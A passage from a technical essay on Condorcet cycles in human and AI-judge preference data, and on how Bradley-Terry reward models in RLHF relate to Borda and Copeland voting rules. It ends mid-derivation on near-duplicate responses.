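The Condorcet winners are unlikely to be due to chance. In one dataset of eight image generators, the winner beat each of the other seven with 60% to 74% of the votes. If coin tosses decided every contest, a set of eight would have a Condorcet winner only one time in 16. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), also found a clear leader in LMArena votes. The von Neumann winner they calculated was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is possible only if no other model in the set beats it.

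The cycles further down are less convincing. Among the image generators, B beat D with 52%, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%. In the image-interpretation votes, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gharat and colleagues take these win rates at face value when they call violations of transitivity common. In three of their datasets, a pair of models needed only one comparison to qualify.

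Another of their cycles involves three small models from 2023: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports the same cycle in 33,000 Arena conversations, but this adds little independent confirmation because both analyses draw on early conversations from the same site. Those 33,000 conversations cover 20 models, which form 190 pairs, so each pair averaged about 174 votes, including ties.

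Cycles like these can disappear as more data are collected. *Game Arena* (2026), which had language models play the social deduction game Werewolf against each other, found cycles when it used a small number of games but none in the full dataset. Game results are not human preferences, but chance can produce cycles in a small sample of either.

### Why a cycle between models may not be a cycle between responses

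Imagine that Arena visitors use only three prompts, all equally common, and that everyone agrees about the responses to each one.

| Prompt | Everyone's ranking of the responses from models A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Fix this code | abc |
| Write a poem | bca |
| Explain this contract | cab |

Model A beats model B on the code and the contract, so it wins two-thirds of their contests. B beats C on the code and the poem, and C beats A on the poem and the contract. The votes on models therefore form a Condorcet cycle, even though everyone agrees on which responses are better for each prompt. A reward model could represent these preferences, because it scores each response to a given prompt and can rank the three models differently for each prompt.

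Pooling votes can also hide cycles. If the majorities on one prompt form a cycle and those on another form an equally strong cycle in the opposite direction, adding them together produces only ties. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two groups of visitors, in which every majority is 80%. The English speakers' majorities rank the models 1, 2, 3, while the Spanish speakers' majorities form a cycle. Whenever English speakers cast more than half the votes, the combined majorities also rank the models 1, 2, 3, which hides the Spanish speakers' cycle.

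Bakshi and colleagues therefore present what their results imply for reward models as a hypothesis. They found some evidence that pooling choices over prompts matters. In a separate experiment with AI judges, they tested whether adding a near-copy of one response to a choice changed the odds between the original and an unrelated response, which should not happen if each response has one fixed score. The log-odds shifted by 0.10 when they pooled the choices over prompts, but by only 0.03 within prompts, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

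They also examined human preferences between summaries, which are closer to the data that reward models use. Comparisons between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as scores predicted, although this effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone. Even if the effect is real, this kind of violation leaves majority rankings intact.

### What pairwise results leave out

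Researchers can't tell from pairwise results alone why majorities are consistent. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that compare six models, though the example also works for six responses to one prompt. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models abcdef and 40% rank them in the exact reverse order. The second consists of ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, including abcfde, bcefad and cdafbe. In both populations, exactly 60% of people prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each of the 15 pairs.

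The population with two rankings is single-peaked on the line from a to f. The population with ten rankings is not single-peaked on any line, because five of the six candidates come last in at least one ranking, and single-peaked rankings can only put the candidates at the two ends of the line last. The ten rankings also include all three of Condorcet's orders of a, b and c (abc, bca and cab), which violates value restriction. The majorities could therefore form a cycle if different numbers of people held each ranking.

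Researchers cannot distinguish these populations from any number of pairwise votes. They can use the votes to check whether majorities form a cycle, but not whether a domain restriction prevents one. They would need to know how the same person judged several pairs, and Arena visitors typically judge different responses, from different models, each time they vote.

### Has anyone counted cycles among responses?

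No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles or Condorcet winners among responses to the same prompt in PRISM, Community Alignment, MultiPref or the HelpSteer datasets.

Most of these datasets could not reveal a cycle, because they have only two responses per prompt or only one person's scores for each set of responses. Averaging several people's scores would not reveal one either. If three annotators' rankings form a Condorcet cycle and each annotator gives their first, second and third choices 3, 2 and 1 points, all three responses average 2 points and appear tied.

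Community Alignment comes closest to answering this question, because for some prompts at least ten people chose their favourite of the same four responses. If more than half of them chose the same response, it is the Condorcet winner within that group, because that majority prefers it to each of the others. Anyone could therefore use the public data to count some of the Condorcet winners. But the data can't prove that a cycle exists, because any set of favourites is compatible with a majority ranking without a cycle.

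Another approach is to estimate how each annotator would have ranked the responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) fits separate weights on 15 features to the choices of each of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. These weights imply a full ranking of any set of responses, so one could use them to count majority cycles, but the paper instead uses them to compare how well various training methods serve each annotator.

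They found that in data on kidney allocation and food donations, people's weights mostly pointed in similar directions and differed in strength. People whose weights differ only in strength rank everything the same way, so they cannot produce a cycle. On Community Alignment, the weights pointed in different directions, so a cycle is possible. But Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights did not improve predictions of these annotators' new choices, so a count of cycles based on such weights might mostly reflect noise in the estimates.

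Cycles among responses are easy to construct. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) did so using responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, if c is more honest than a, a is more honest than b, and b is more helpful than c, then judging the first two pairs by honesty and the last by helpfulness produces a cycle. The four resulting datasets, each with between 216 and 363 cases, are useful for testing whether a model can learn cyclic preferences. But they don't measure how often majority preferences form cycles, because the constructed preferences need not be held by anyone.

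### How many judgements would it take?

Suppose that 55% of a population prefers response a to response b, and a researcher wants to establish this by asking n randomly chosen people. If the population were evenly split, the share who chose a would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To limit false alarms to 5%, the researcher declares a majority for a only if the share is at least 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true share of 55% has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold. With a true share of 55%, the standard deviation is 0.497/√n, so

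0.05 = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / √n,

which gives n ≈ 620. (A test that allows for a majority in either direction needs about 780.) The number rises steeply as the majority gets narrower.

| True majority | People needed |
|---|---|
| 67% | 54 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

By this standard, confirming the cycle among image generators would take nearly 4,000 votes on each of two pairs and about 15,000 on the third. Even Bakshi and colleagues' main analysis, with 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs of models, averaged only 430 per pair.

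A more sophisticated analysis could not avoid the problem. Xing proves a lower limit on the number of judgements any method needs just to guess which of two responses is better. For a 55–45 split, a method needs at least 81 judgements to be right at least 95% of the time, and this limit roughly quadruples each time the margin halves.

A cycle requires three majorities. If each true majority were 55% and a separate group of 620 people judged each pair, the researcher would have about an 80% chance of confirming each majority, but about a 51% chance of confirming all three (0.8³). Raising the chance of confirming all three to 80% would take about 960 people per pair, or 2,900 judgements for one prompt. It could also be done with about 1,000 people who each ranked all three responses. Detecting even the strongest possible cycle, with three majorities of two-thirds, would take about 85 people.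 Community Alignment has ten or more people per prompt, so it would be too small even if they had ranked every response.

Small groups also produce false cycles. Suppose the true majorities are 55% for a over b, 55% for b over c and 60% for a over c, almost exactly what the Bradley–Terry model would predict. If a different group of 11 people judges each pair, the majorities will form a cycle 20% of the time. With 620 people per pair, this would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

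Small panels can mislead even when everyone ranks all three responses. Suppose 51% of a population ranks them abc, 24.5% bca and 24.5% cab. The majority ranking is abc, but a random panel of 11 would have a cycle about 41% of the time, because only 51% of the population prefers a to c and a small panel can easily reverse that majority. Frequent cycles in small panels, even across many prompts, don't prove that the population's majorities cycle.

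## Are AI judges' preferences more consistent than people's?

Asking thousands of people to compare responses is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes Nectar, a dataset of GPT-4's judgements of seven responses to each of 183,000 prompts. Many experiments with Nash learning from human feedback also use an AI judge's preferences.

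A single judge that weighs several criteria can produce a Condorcet cycle because its criteria can rank responses differently, just as people in a group can. The three answers about the sky ranked a, b, c on accuracy; b, c, a on tone; and c, a, b on brevity. A judge that picks whichever response is better on two of the three criteria will prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A judge that instead scored each response on each criterion and added the scores with fixed weights could not cycle.

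### Cycles and near-ties

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' responses to 805 instructions. They used GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders, and averaged the probability it gave to each response. If the average was between 47.5% and 52.5%, they called the pair a tie. For several sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the three pairwise verdicts did not fit any ranking, even one with ties.

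They also repeated the count without calling near-ties ties, which leaves almost nothing but true cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, near-ties as ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, near-ties as ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One well ahead of two close ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close ones well ahead of one | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
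| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, much more often than either judge did. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic most often when the models were closely matched, and the same pattern held across all sets of three from 20 models.

Even a low rate of cycles can matter when there are many responses. If 2.9% of triples form cycles, ten responses will contain 3.4 cycles on average, and a single cycle is enough to prevent any reward model from matching all of the judge's preferences. With four responses, at most about 11% of prompts would have a cycle.

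Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but this depends on how near-ties are treated. When they counted only cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo had fewer than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four comparisons. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations therefore involve near-ties, such as when a ties with b and b ties with c, but a beats c. Both judges are several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

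### How position bias creates cycles and false ties

Many AI judges have a position bias: they favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first response shown will produce a cycle if it is shown a before b, b before c and c before a, even though it has no preference among the three. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to this extreme. Swapping the order changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

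Averaging over both orders removes such cycles but can leave false ties. Suppose a judge has a consistent score for every response. The log-odds that it picks a over b are the difference in their scores, d, plus a bonus β if a comes first or minus β if b does. Averaged over the two orders, the probability that a wins is

½ · [σ(d + β) + σ(d − β)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The averaged win rate is above one half exactly when d is positive, so the averaged verdicts follow the scores and cannot cycle. But a large β pulls every result towards one half. With β = 4, a response that leads by 1 point wins 52.0% of the time, which counts as a tie under the 47.5–52.5% rule, and one that leads by 2 points wins 55.8%. If a leads b by 1 point and b leads c by 1 point, then a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c. Xu and colleagues would count this judge as non-transitive, even though its scores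 are consistent.

For three closely matched models, Xu and colleagues separated the instructions where the order of the responses affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts from those where it didn't. Only one of the 217 unaffected instructions had verdicts that fitted no ranking, compared with 67 of the other 588. They infer from that one case that position bias is not the only cause, but a single case is weak evidence. The comparison also doesn't prove that position bias caused the other 67, because order tends to matter most when two responses are about equally good, and such responses would produce more inconsistencies even without position bias.

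### What a round robin changes

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models, which form 1,140 triples. A cycle appeared when they used only one verdict per instruction, with the responses in random order.

The averaged verdicts still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, so under that model the two should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline model, so small discrepancies like this can make the ranking depend on which baseline is used. Only 20% of the 20 models kept the same position regardless of which one was the baseline.

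The researchers therefore recommend a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. With a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, the round robin raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The length correction helped much more, having already raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. A round robin doesn't remove cycles, and, as with Borda scores, the ranking can depend on which models take part.

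### The same judge can cycle or not

Whether a judge's preferences form a cycle also depends on how developers turn its output into a verdict. Wang and colleagues had judges score each response separately on a scale from 1 to 9, which gives a probability for each possible score. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give each response any of three scores.

| Response | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
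| a | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

The three averages are tied, and comparing averages can never produce a cycle. One of the other methods Wang and colleagues tested counts how often one response's score would beat another's. That method produces a cycle in this example, because a beats b in five of the nine combinations, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five.

Their main results concern accuracy on pairs for which people had established the better response. The average of a judge's output was more accurate than its single most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Accuracy also depended on how position bias was handled. When Llama-3.1-8B could answer "better", "worse" or "tie", taking its most likely answer in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. Combining the probabilities first gave 73.1%, because a judge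 that contradicts itself when the order changes often gives one of its two answers a higher probability.

Asking a judge to write out its reasoning first can increase the number of cycles. In the test with closely matched models, this roughly doubled GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, from 23 to 47 of the 805 instructions, although its verdicts depended less on order. Wang and colleagues found that judges put nearly all their probability on one answer after reasoning, which likely explains the increase, because a near-tie can become a firm verdict for whichever answer the reasoning happened to favor.

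Developers can also avoid cycles by asking the judge for a full ranking. When GPT-4o ranked six responses at once, it agreed with human preferences on 86.8% of pairs, almost the same as the 87.3% when it compared two at a time. But ranking all six at once also produced the most position bias of the listwise methods tested, so a judge without cycles can still be unreliable.

### Removing inconsistent judgements

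Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to make AI judges more consistent by filtering their training data. For each question, they drew an arrow between every two responses showing which the judge preferred, or arrows both ways if swapping the order changed the verdict. They then looked for groups of three or more responses where the arrows lead from any member to any other, leaving out groups made up entirely of ties. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of responses were in such a group.

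Ties can raise that figure even when there are no cycles of strict preferences, so it isn't comparable to the 3% cycle rate. For example, if seven responses are in a clear order, except that each one ties with the next, the ties link all seven into one group and the measure is 100%.

Within each group, the researchers ranked the responses by their number of wins and discarded the judgements that disagreed with this ranking, about 20% of the data. They then trained a small judge on the rest. With this judge, 50.5% of responses were in inconsistent groups, compared with 64.3% for a judge trained on all the data. Discarding 20% of the data at random made little difference, so the improvement depended on which judgements were removed.

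Agreement with human judgements rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A bigger gain might be expected if most of the discarded judgements were mistakes, but people agree with each other only about 66% of the time on this kind of data, which leaves little room for improvement. The filter would also have removed any real cycle, because it replaces each group's preferences with a ranking.

### Consistent within a run, or stable across runs?

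In Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, the judges were three small open models and the options were people in need. The models decided which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. The researchers measured consistency as

1 − (number of cycles of three) / (largest possible number).

In a large set, at most a quarter of all triples can be cycles. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cycles. Position bias could have caused some of these cycles, since each pair appeared in one random order rather than both.

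Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed constant as they added cases, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores it would shrink towards zero. They take this as a sign that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. But they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from one set of comparisons. On average, a random subset has the same share of cycles as the full set, whatever caused the cycles, so this result isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

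An AI judge can make many contradictory comparisons and still produce a stable ranking, since averaging many comparisons can hide the contradictions among them. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next on all four datasets, but it usually had the most cycles. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on every dataset, but its rankings were less stable.

### Several consistent orderings in one model

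A language model gives varying answers to the same question. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that these answers come from several orderings, each internally consistent. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four domains: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with the items in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

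One ordering plus independent noise could not explain the models' choices. In all four domains, every model violated strong stochastic transitivity more than such noise would produce, even when the wording and the order were fixed. Some of these violations were cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

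Their alternative is a mixture. Each time the model answers, it uses ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores. The overall probability of picking i over j is

Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(score of i in ordering k − score of j in ordering k)].

If a model uses the orderings abc, bca and cab a third of the time each, its choices form the same cycle as Condorcet's three voters. Two orderings are enough if the model follows one of them less firmly. For example, it might almost always follow abc when using it, but prefer each response to the next with odds of only 3 to 1 when using cba.

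| Choice | Using abc (40% of the time) | Using cba (60% of the time) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| b over c | 100% | 25% | 55% |
| c over a | 0% | 90% | 54% |

The overall choices form a cycle, even though the two orderings are exact opposites.

Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture with a single ordering by fitting both to four fifths of the pairs and predicting the choices in the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture, which allowed up to five orderings, predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains, shown only in a chart, were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

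Mixtures don't explain all of the inconsistency, though. OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives were among the most inconsistent in the study, yet the best fit for them had only one ordering. Several orderings also don't imply several sets of values. In one of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings of cities by population, Denver was third, and in another it was 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, so the two orderings reflect confusion about a fact.

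### How do people compare?

No published study appears to have counted cycles in both AI judges' and individual people's preferences over the same responses. The runaway-car dilemmas offer a rough comparison, because Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to votes from a human crowd. They measured the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. It was 2.6 for the crowd and ranged from 1.0 (Gemma 4 31B) to 4.9 (DeepSeek-R1 14B) for the models. Four of the seven models had a higher number than the crowd, which suggests that a single model's choices can be as mixed as those of many people, though one of those four estimates was unreliable.

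In the small study mentioned earlier, people preferred the same response 68% of the time when asked again after three days. GPT-4-Turbo kept its preference between closely matched models' responses about 60% of the time when the order of the responses changed. The tasks were too different to say which was more consistent, but neither was close to perfectly consistent.

### Errors or conflicting criteria?

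Developers should average or filter out an AI judge's preference cycles if they are errors. But if the cycles reflect a real conflict between criteria such as accuracy and brevity, filtering hides a conflict that people may share.

For judgements of responses, the evidence so far favours errors as the explanation for cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common between closely matched models, and almost all occurred on instructions where the order of the responses affected a verdict. Xu and colleagues gave it a checklist of criteria for each instruction, which should have reduced the cycles if it was switching criteria from one pair to the next. The number of cycles stayed at 23, though the checklists may have been too coarse to settle close calls.

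The evidence for real conflict is stronger in the moral dilemmas, where the models' inconsistency persisted over many repetitions with fixed wording and order. Human votes on these dilemmas split into recognisable positions, with 59% of the weight on an ordering that protected children and pregnant women and 26% on one that protected doctors and executives. But the models were also inconsistent about city populations, where no values conflict, so persistence alone doesn't show that a cycle comes from competing criteria.

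A better test would start with cycles that persist by clear margins when the judge compares the same responses many times in both orders. Researchers could then ask the judge to compare those responses separately on accuracy, tone and brevity. If conflict between these criteria causes the cycle, each criterion should give a consistent ranking, the rankings should combine to produce the original cycle, and telling the judge to consider only one criterion should remove it. If the judge still cycles on accuracy alone, error is the better explanation. Three solutions to the same maths problem, containing one, two and three mistakes, would make a useful control, because any persistent cycle in judgements of their accuracy must be an error.

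## Would ordinary reward modelling follow the majority if the restrictions held?

If annotators' preferences were single-peaked and an odd number of annotators judged each prompt, the majority preferences would form a ranking that some reward model could match. But developers instead look for the scores that best fit the comparisons, and those scores can put the Condorcet winner second.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda scores

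Take one prompt with n responses, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. Let p(i, k) be the share who prefer response i to response k, and let each response have its own score, independent of the others. The Bradley–Terry fit maximises

Σ p(i, k) · log σ(r(i) − r(k)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

summed over all pairs in both orders. If r(i) rises slightly, this sum changes at the rate

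Σₖ [p(i, k) − σ(r(i) − r(k))].

At the best fit the rate is zero for every response, so

Σₖ p(i, k) = Σₖ σ(r(i) − r(k)).

The left-hand side is response i's Borda total, which is its Borda score times n − 1. The right-hand side is the total that the fitted model predicts. If the model scores i above j, it gives i a better chance than j of beating each remaining response, and a better than even chance of beating j. Response i therefore has a higher predicted total than j, and so a higher Borda total. Equal model scores give equal totals, so the model's scores and the Borda scores rank the responses identically.

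Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. The result can fail if annotators compare some pairs more often than others, but it still holds if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same source. Common responses then count for more in the Borda score.

### Five annotators on one line

Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses abc, and the other two rank them bca. These preferences are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, because nobody ranks b last. Three annotators rank a first, so it beats each of the others by three votes to two, and the majority ranking is abc.

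| Response | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.00 |

Response b gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that b would win 58% of comparisons with a, although 60% of annotators prefer a. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rankings, with colours in place of responses, to show that RLHF can fail to select the majority's favourite.

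The next stage of training magnifies the error. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), so with τ = 0.1 the gap of 0.31 multiplies the ratio of b's probability to a's by about 21.

With more responses, Borda scores can go against much larger majorities. Suppose that a share q of annotators rank n responses in alphabetical order, and the rest do the same but put a last. These preferences are single-peaked too. Response a's Borda total is q(n − 1), and b's is q(n − 2) + (1 − q)(n − 1), so b scores higher whenever q is below (n − 1)/n. With ten responses, b gets a higher reward than a even if 89% of annotators rank a first.

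The fitted scores follow the majorities whenever the preference shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Then, if a majority prefers i to j, i does at least as well as j against every third response, so i has the higher Borda total. Single-peakedness doesn't guarantee strong stochastic transitivity. In the example, 60% of annotators prefer a to b and everyone prefers b to c, so the condition would require everyone to prefer a to c, but only 60% do. The votes on models that Gharat and colleagues studied didn't satisfy the condition either.

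Without c in the comparison set, a would get a higher reward than b. One could still argue that b is the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable, though critics of the rule reply that it rewards blandness.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF does find the Condorcet winner under realistic conditions. Its theorem assumes that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form cycles. If one response wins all of its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. If all the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

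This works because every preference share is then either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda total is its number of wins. A response that wins every comparison has n − 1 wins, and no other response can have more than n − 2. Social choice theorists call ranking by the number of pairwise majority wins the Copeland rule.

The proof has a gap when a response wins every comparison. No finite score is high enough for that response, because its predicted number of wins is always less than n − 1. A small penalty on large scores closes the gap by keeping scores finite. With the penalty, a response's actual number of wins at the best fit equals its predicted number plus a fixed multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so responses with more wins still get higher scores.

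When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their judgements with a single majority label before fitting. They prove that if every annotator ranks all the responses, the resulting reward model respects unanimous preferences, ranks any Condorcet winner first, and reproduces the majority ranking whenever there is one. (They break tied votes arbitrarily.)

In the five-annotator example, a beats b and c, and b beats c, so a has two wins, b has one and c has none. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, the fitted scores are about 1.8 for a, 0 for b and −1.8 for c, so a now comes first. The same method works whenever an odd number of annotators have single-peaked preferences, and the developer doesn't need to know which line the responses lie on.

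However, majority labels discard the size of each majority. The unanimous preference for b over c now counts the same as the three-to-two preference for a over b, so the two gaps in score are equal. In a three-way cycle, each response wins one comparison, so all three tie.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects already reduce their data to majority labels. This may help reconcile conflicting descriptions of RLHF. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call methods based on reward models "akin to computing Copeland Winners". That is accurate for majority labels, but fitting a reward model to the separate judgements of several annotators produces a Borda ranking.

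### Whose majority does a single label record?

The theorem about single labels depends on how developers collect a dataset, not on what people prefer. It would hold even if the annotators had chosen by tossing coins. If one response happened to win all its comparisons, the reward model would still rank it first.

Suppose a developer picks one of the five annotators at random to label each pair. The label always favours b over c, while a has a 60% chance of beating b and, separately, a 60% chance of beating c.

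| Labels | Chance | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b and c | 36% | a |
| b beats a and c | 40% | b |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | 24% | Three-way tie |

The reward model matches the labels in the first two cases, as the theorem requires. But it ranks b first more often than it ranks a first, even though a is the Condorcet winner among the annotators.

The odds are better if one annotator labels all three pairs, because a then comes first 60% of the time. This may be closer to real practice. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, for which each annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, which cannot form a cycle. But the reward model then follows one person on each prompt.

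A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has labelled, so it can't treat every response separately. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that it computes the score only from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Responses with the same embedding therefore get the same score, and the fit depends on the average of their labels.

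Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish between a thousand prompts or between their corresponding responses a, b and c, and a separately chosen random annotator compares each pair of responses to each prompt. On average, a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b always beats c. These are the original preference shares, so b again gets the highest reward. The same happens if one annotator ranks all three responses to each prompt. A reward model that distinguishes every prompt reproduces individual annotators' preferences, while one that pools similar prompts again ranks responses by Borda score.

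The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why RLHF works well. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" because developers use one label per pair to save money.

Majority labels also require enough annotators for the majority to be representative. Suppose 60% of a large population rank the responses abc and 40% rank them bca. If a random panel ranks all three responses and the developer uses its majority labels, a comes first 65% of the time with three annotators, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more annotators and data than standard RLHF.

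### When responses share the same weights

So far, each response has had its own score, but real reward models compute scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that this can make a linear reward reverse a unanimous preference. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy show how this happens with a construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

The following example adapts it. Each of four responses has a rating out of ten for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Two annotators care only about helpfulness, and a third only about harmlessness.

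| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.0 | 9.0 | −1.13 |
| x | 1.1 | 9.1 | −1.14 |
| y | 2.0 | 5.0 | −0.67 |
| z | 8.0 | 0.0 | −0.26 |

All three annotators prefer x to w, because x is more helpful and more harmless. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of about −0.03 and harmlessness a weight of about −0.12. Since both weights are negative, w gets a higher reward than x.

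The other five pairs cause this. In each of them, the more helpful response wins by two votes to one, so the best fit spaces z, y and w fairly evenly. But z is six points more helpful than y, while y is only one point more helpful than w. If the reward depended only on helpfulness, the gap in reward between z and y would be six times the gap between y and w. A negative weight on harmlessness evens out these gaps. It also reverses the order of x and w, but this adds little to the loss because the two responses are so similar that they get nearly the same reward.

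Free scores could not produce this reversal. Anyone who prefers w to a third response must also prefer x to it, so x always has the higher Borda total.

More flexible reward models can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. But the proofs need more responses as the models become more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree ten. These results show that no fixed amount of flexibility guarantees unanimity, but they don't show that large reward models often violate it.

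In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often a linear reward reverses people's preferences in real data. They used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic of debate. They took 2,000 statements from 500 topics, represented each by 768 numbers, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. It reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of majority preferences that were not unanimous.

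The unanimous reversals are good evidence that shared weights cause errors, because scores fitted to all five rankings without shared weights would have produced none. The other reversals are harder to interpret, since Borda scores can overrule a majority even without shared weights. A method that penalises reversals directly reduced the two figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same rankings they used to fit the rewards, so the improvement may not carry over to new statements.

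The dataset also contains several people's rankings of the same model-written texts, which PRISM and Community Alignment lack. Researchers could use these rankings to count Condorcet cycles and test for single-peakedness, at least for statements about public issues.

Majority labels only partly solve the problem of shared weights. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. When no weights can, the reward model must reverse at least one majority, and the labels don't show which majorities are unanimous. Ge and colleagues also prove that no linear method using only majority labels can always respect unanimity.

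Their remedy ranks responses from the top down. Each step adds the response with the most pairwise wins among those that some choice of weights could put next without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and matches the majority ranking whenever some weights can reproduce it, provided that a linear reward could also reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. If the differences in features between compared responses point equally often in every direction and are all the same size, a linear reward respects unanimity under some further assumptions, but it can still fail to follow the majority.

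### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicates can also change which response has the highest Borda score. In the five-annotator example, suppose the comparison set contains several versions of each response, and annotators split evenly between versions of the same one. Let A, B and C be the shares of the set that are versions of a, b and c. Counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win, the Borda scores are

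a: 0.5A + 0.6B + 0.6C

b: 0.4A + 0.5B + 1.0C.

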